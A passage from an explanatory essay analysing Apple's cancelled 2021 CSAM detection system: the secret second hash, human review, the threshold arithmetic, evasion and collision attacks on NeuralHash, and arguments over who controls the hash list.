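The second function's value depends on secrecy. As Educated Guesswork explains, an attacker who knew both functions might craft a photo that matched under both. A function that runs only on servers is harder to extract than NeuralHash, which Apple installed on every device. If the second function leaked, Apple could replace it without updating phones. But the child-safety organisations would have to recompute their lists, because Apple does not have the original pictures. They would probably have to run the function themselves, which creates more places where it could leak.

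Keeping the second hash secret is not enough if photos crafted to fool NeuralHash also fool the second hash. Educated Guesswork suggested that the two functions might have a similar structure but use different features of the picture, and called on Apple to publish statistics on how often they agree on different pictures. Images altered to fool one neural network sometimes fool another, but outsiders could not measure how often this would happen with Apple's two functions because Apple never disclosed the second.

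The next table shows how this rate affects an account with 31 crafted photos, assuming each photo has the same independent chance of passing the second hash.

| Share of crafted photos that pass | Expected number out of 31 | Chance that at least one passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.03 | 3% |
| 1% | 0.3 | 27% |
| 10% | 3.1 | 96% |

Apple does not specify how many photos the second hash must confirm before a reviewer sees them. If one is enough, a carry-over rate of 10% makes the layer almost useless. If all 31 must pass, the layer would stop practically every attack at the same carry-over rate, but it would also discard many genuine cases. For example, if the second hash recognises 95% of genuine copies, an offender with 31 matches would reach human review only 20% of the time. A sensible rule would require several confirmed photos, but not all 31.

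The low resolution may help, because shrinking a photo removes some of an attacker's fine changes, but it also removes detail that the second hash could use to distinguish two pictures.

Struppek and colleagues also suggest a hidden hash on the server as a defence against collisions, but object that the provider would need access to users' pictures. Apple's vouchers limit that access to low-resolution versions of matching photos, and only after the number of matches passes the threshold. Even a successful attack would not reveal the victim's other photos.

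The same restriction prevents the second hash from helping against evasion. If an altered abuse image does not match under NeuralHash, its voucher stays locked and the second hash never runs on the image. To catch such images, Apple would have to run the second hash on every upload, which would require access to every photo.

### Human review

The reviewers decide only whether the low-resolution version of a photo shows child sexual abuse. They do not compare it with a listed picture, because Apple does not have the listed pictures. If the photo does not show abuse, they take no action against the account and refer the case to Apple's engineers. A crafted photo of a dog or a landscape would not lead to a report, even if it had falsely matched on both hashes. Lawful pornography would be harder to judge at low resolution, so an attacker could choose it.

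Human review also takes time. Struppek and colleagues warn that attackers could overload the system by spreading crafted images across many devices. If 10,000 accounts each had 31 crafted photos that passed the second hash, reviewers would have 310,000 pictures to check, which would take about 860 hours at ten seconds each. According to Educated Guesswork, human review should prevent most false reports to the police, but it would not work well if reviewers had too many cases.

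### Why evasion remained easy

The simplest way to avoid the system was to switch off iCloud Photos, since Apple checked only photos being uploaded there. Educated Guesswork concludes that the design assumed nobody would seriously try to evade it, and finds no clear countermeasure. Its earlier overview suggested that Apple could add the hashes of altered copies to the list or make NeuralHash less sensitive to particular changes. Jain and colleagues' experiments with PDQ suggest that adding hashes may not help much, because repeated attacks on one picture produced widely different hashes.

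The threshold makes evasion easier still. The server can open nothing until more than 30 images match, so an offender does not have to alter every picture. Ordinary misses can also keep a collection below the threshold. At the 64.7% miss rate that Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel measured on celebrity photographs, an offender would need about 88 known images before the expected number of matches reached 31. Even at a lower miss rate, a collection of 40 or 50 known images could go unreported.

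The system also relies on the device to follow the protocol. Bhowmick and colleagues state that the result need not be correct otherwise. A modified device could send meaningless vouchers, or so many synthetic ones that the server could no longer easily pick out the real shares. The protocol would still protect the list from such a device. Apple could notice an excess of synthetic vouchers, but it could not recover matches that the device never reported. Apple's main defence was its control over the software that devices run.

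### Who controls the list

Apple defended the system on grounds of privacy as well as accuracy. It said that it would learn nothing about photos that did not match, and that the two-jurisdiction rule would stop any single government from adding a picture to the list. Every device worldwide would receive the same list, and users could compare a fingerprint of it with one that Apple published. Auditors could check that Apple had built the list only from the hashes the organisations had supplied. Human reviewers would also refuse to report a political cartoon, even if somebody had added it to the list. Pinkas praised the combination of well-tested cryptographic techniques in *Technical Assessment of CSAM Detection*, a review that Apple published.

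Educated Guesswork doubts that these measures prove as much as Apple claimed. Two governments could agree to put each other's pictures on their lists. Apple could also distribute one worldwide list and then apply different rules on its servers for each country, for example by using the second hash to compare matches with a national list. A user who checks the fingerprint also has to trust the phone to display it correctly.

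Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *Bugs in our Pockets*, reject scanning on users' devices in general. They argue that only policy would stop such a system from searching for other material, and that users cannot predict or audit what it searches for. They also warn that criminals, hostile states and abusive partners could exploit weaknesses in the devices. They say Apple used some of the best experts in security and cryptography but still failed to design a secure, trustworthy and effective system. A better second hash would not answer their objection, because it does not depend on a flaw in the cryptography.

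### Did the published collisions matter?

Soon after NeuralHash was extracted in August 2021, Cory Cornelius produced two different images with the same code. Eric Rescorla, who writes Educated Guesswork, argued that this changed little because Apple already had three countermeasures: the blinded list, the second hash and human review. He thought the only real surprise was that a version of NeuralHash was already on people's devices.

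Struppek and colleagues drew a much stronger conclusion from their larger experiment, arguing that nobody should install NeuralHash or similar systems on users' devices. They describe how a government could alter protest pictures to match listed hashes, spread them on social media, and identify the people who save them.

The two positions are partly about different things, because Struppek and colleagues attacked only the hash, not the threshold, the second hash or the reviewers. Their success rate of about 90% is therefore not the rate at which Apple would have reported innocent people. Rescorla's argument is convincing against an outsider who wants to frame somebody, provided the reviewers can keep up. It is weaker against a government that can pressure Apple, because Apple runs the second hash and employs the reviewers. The later layers then protect users only as long as Apple keeps its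 promise not to cooperate.

Neither argument makes the system better at finding altered abuse images. Struppek and colleagues expect that training NeuralHash on altered images would make it more resistant, but doubt that neural networks will ever be fully robust.

### Cancellation

Apple never deployed the system. By early September 2021 it had agreed to postpone the launch, according to *A (late) Layman's Overview of the Technology Behind Apple's CSAM Detection*. It cancelled the plan in 2022. No company appears to have deployed a comparable combination of layers since, so there is no operational data on how many crafted photos the second hash would have stopped or how many known images the exact match would have missed.
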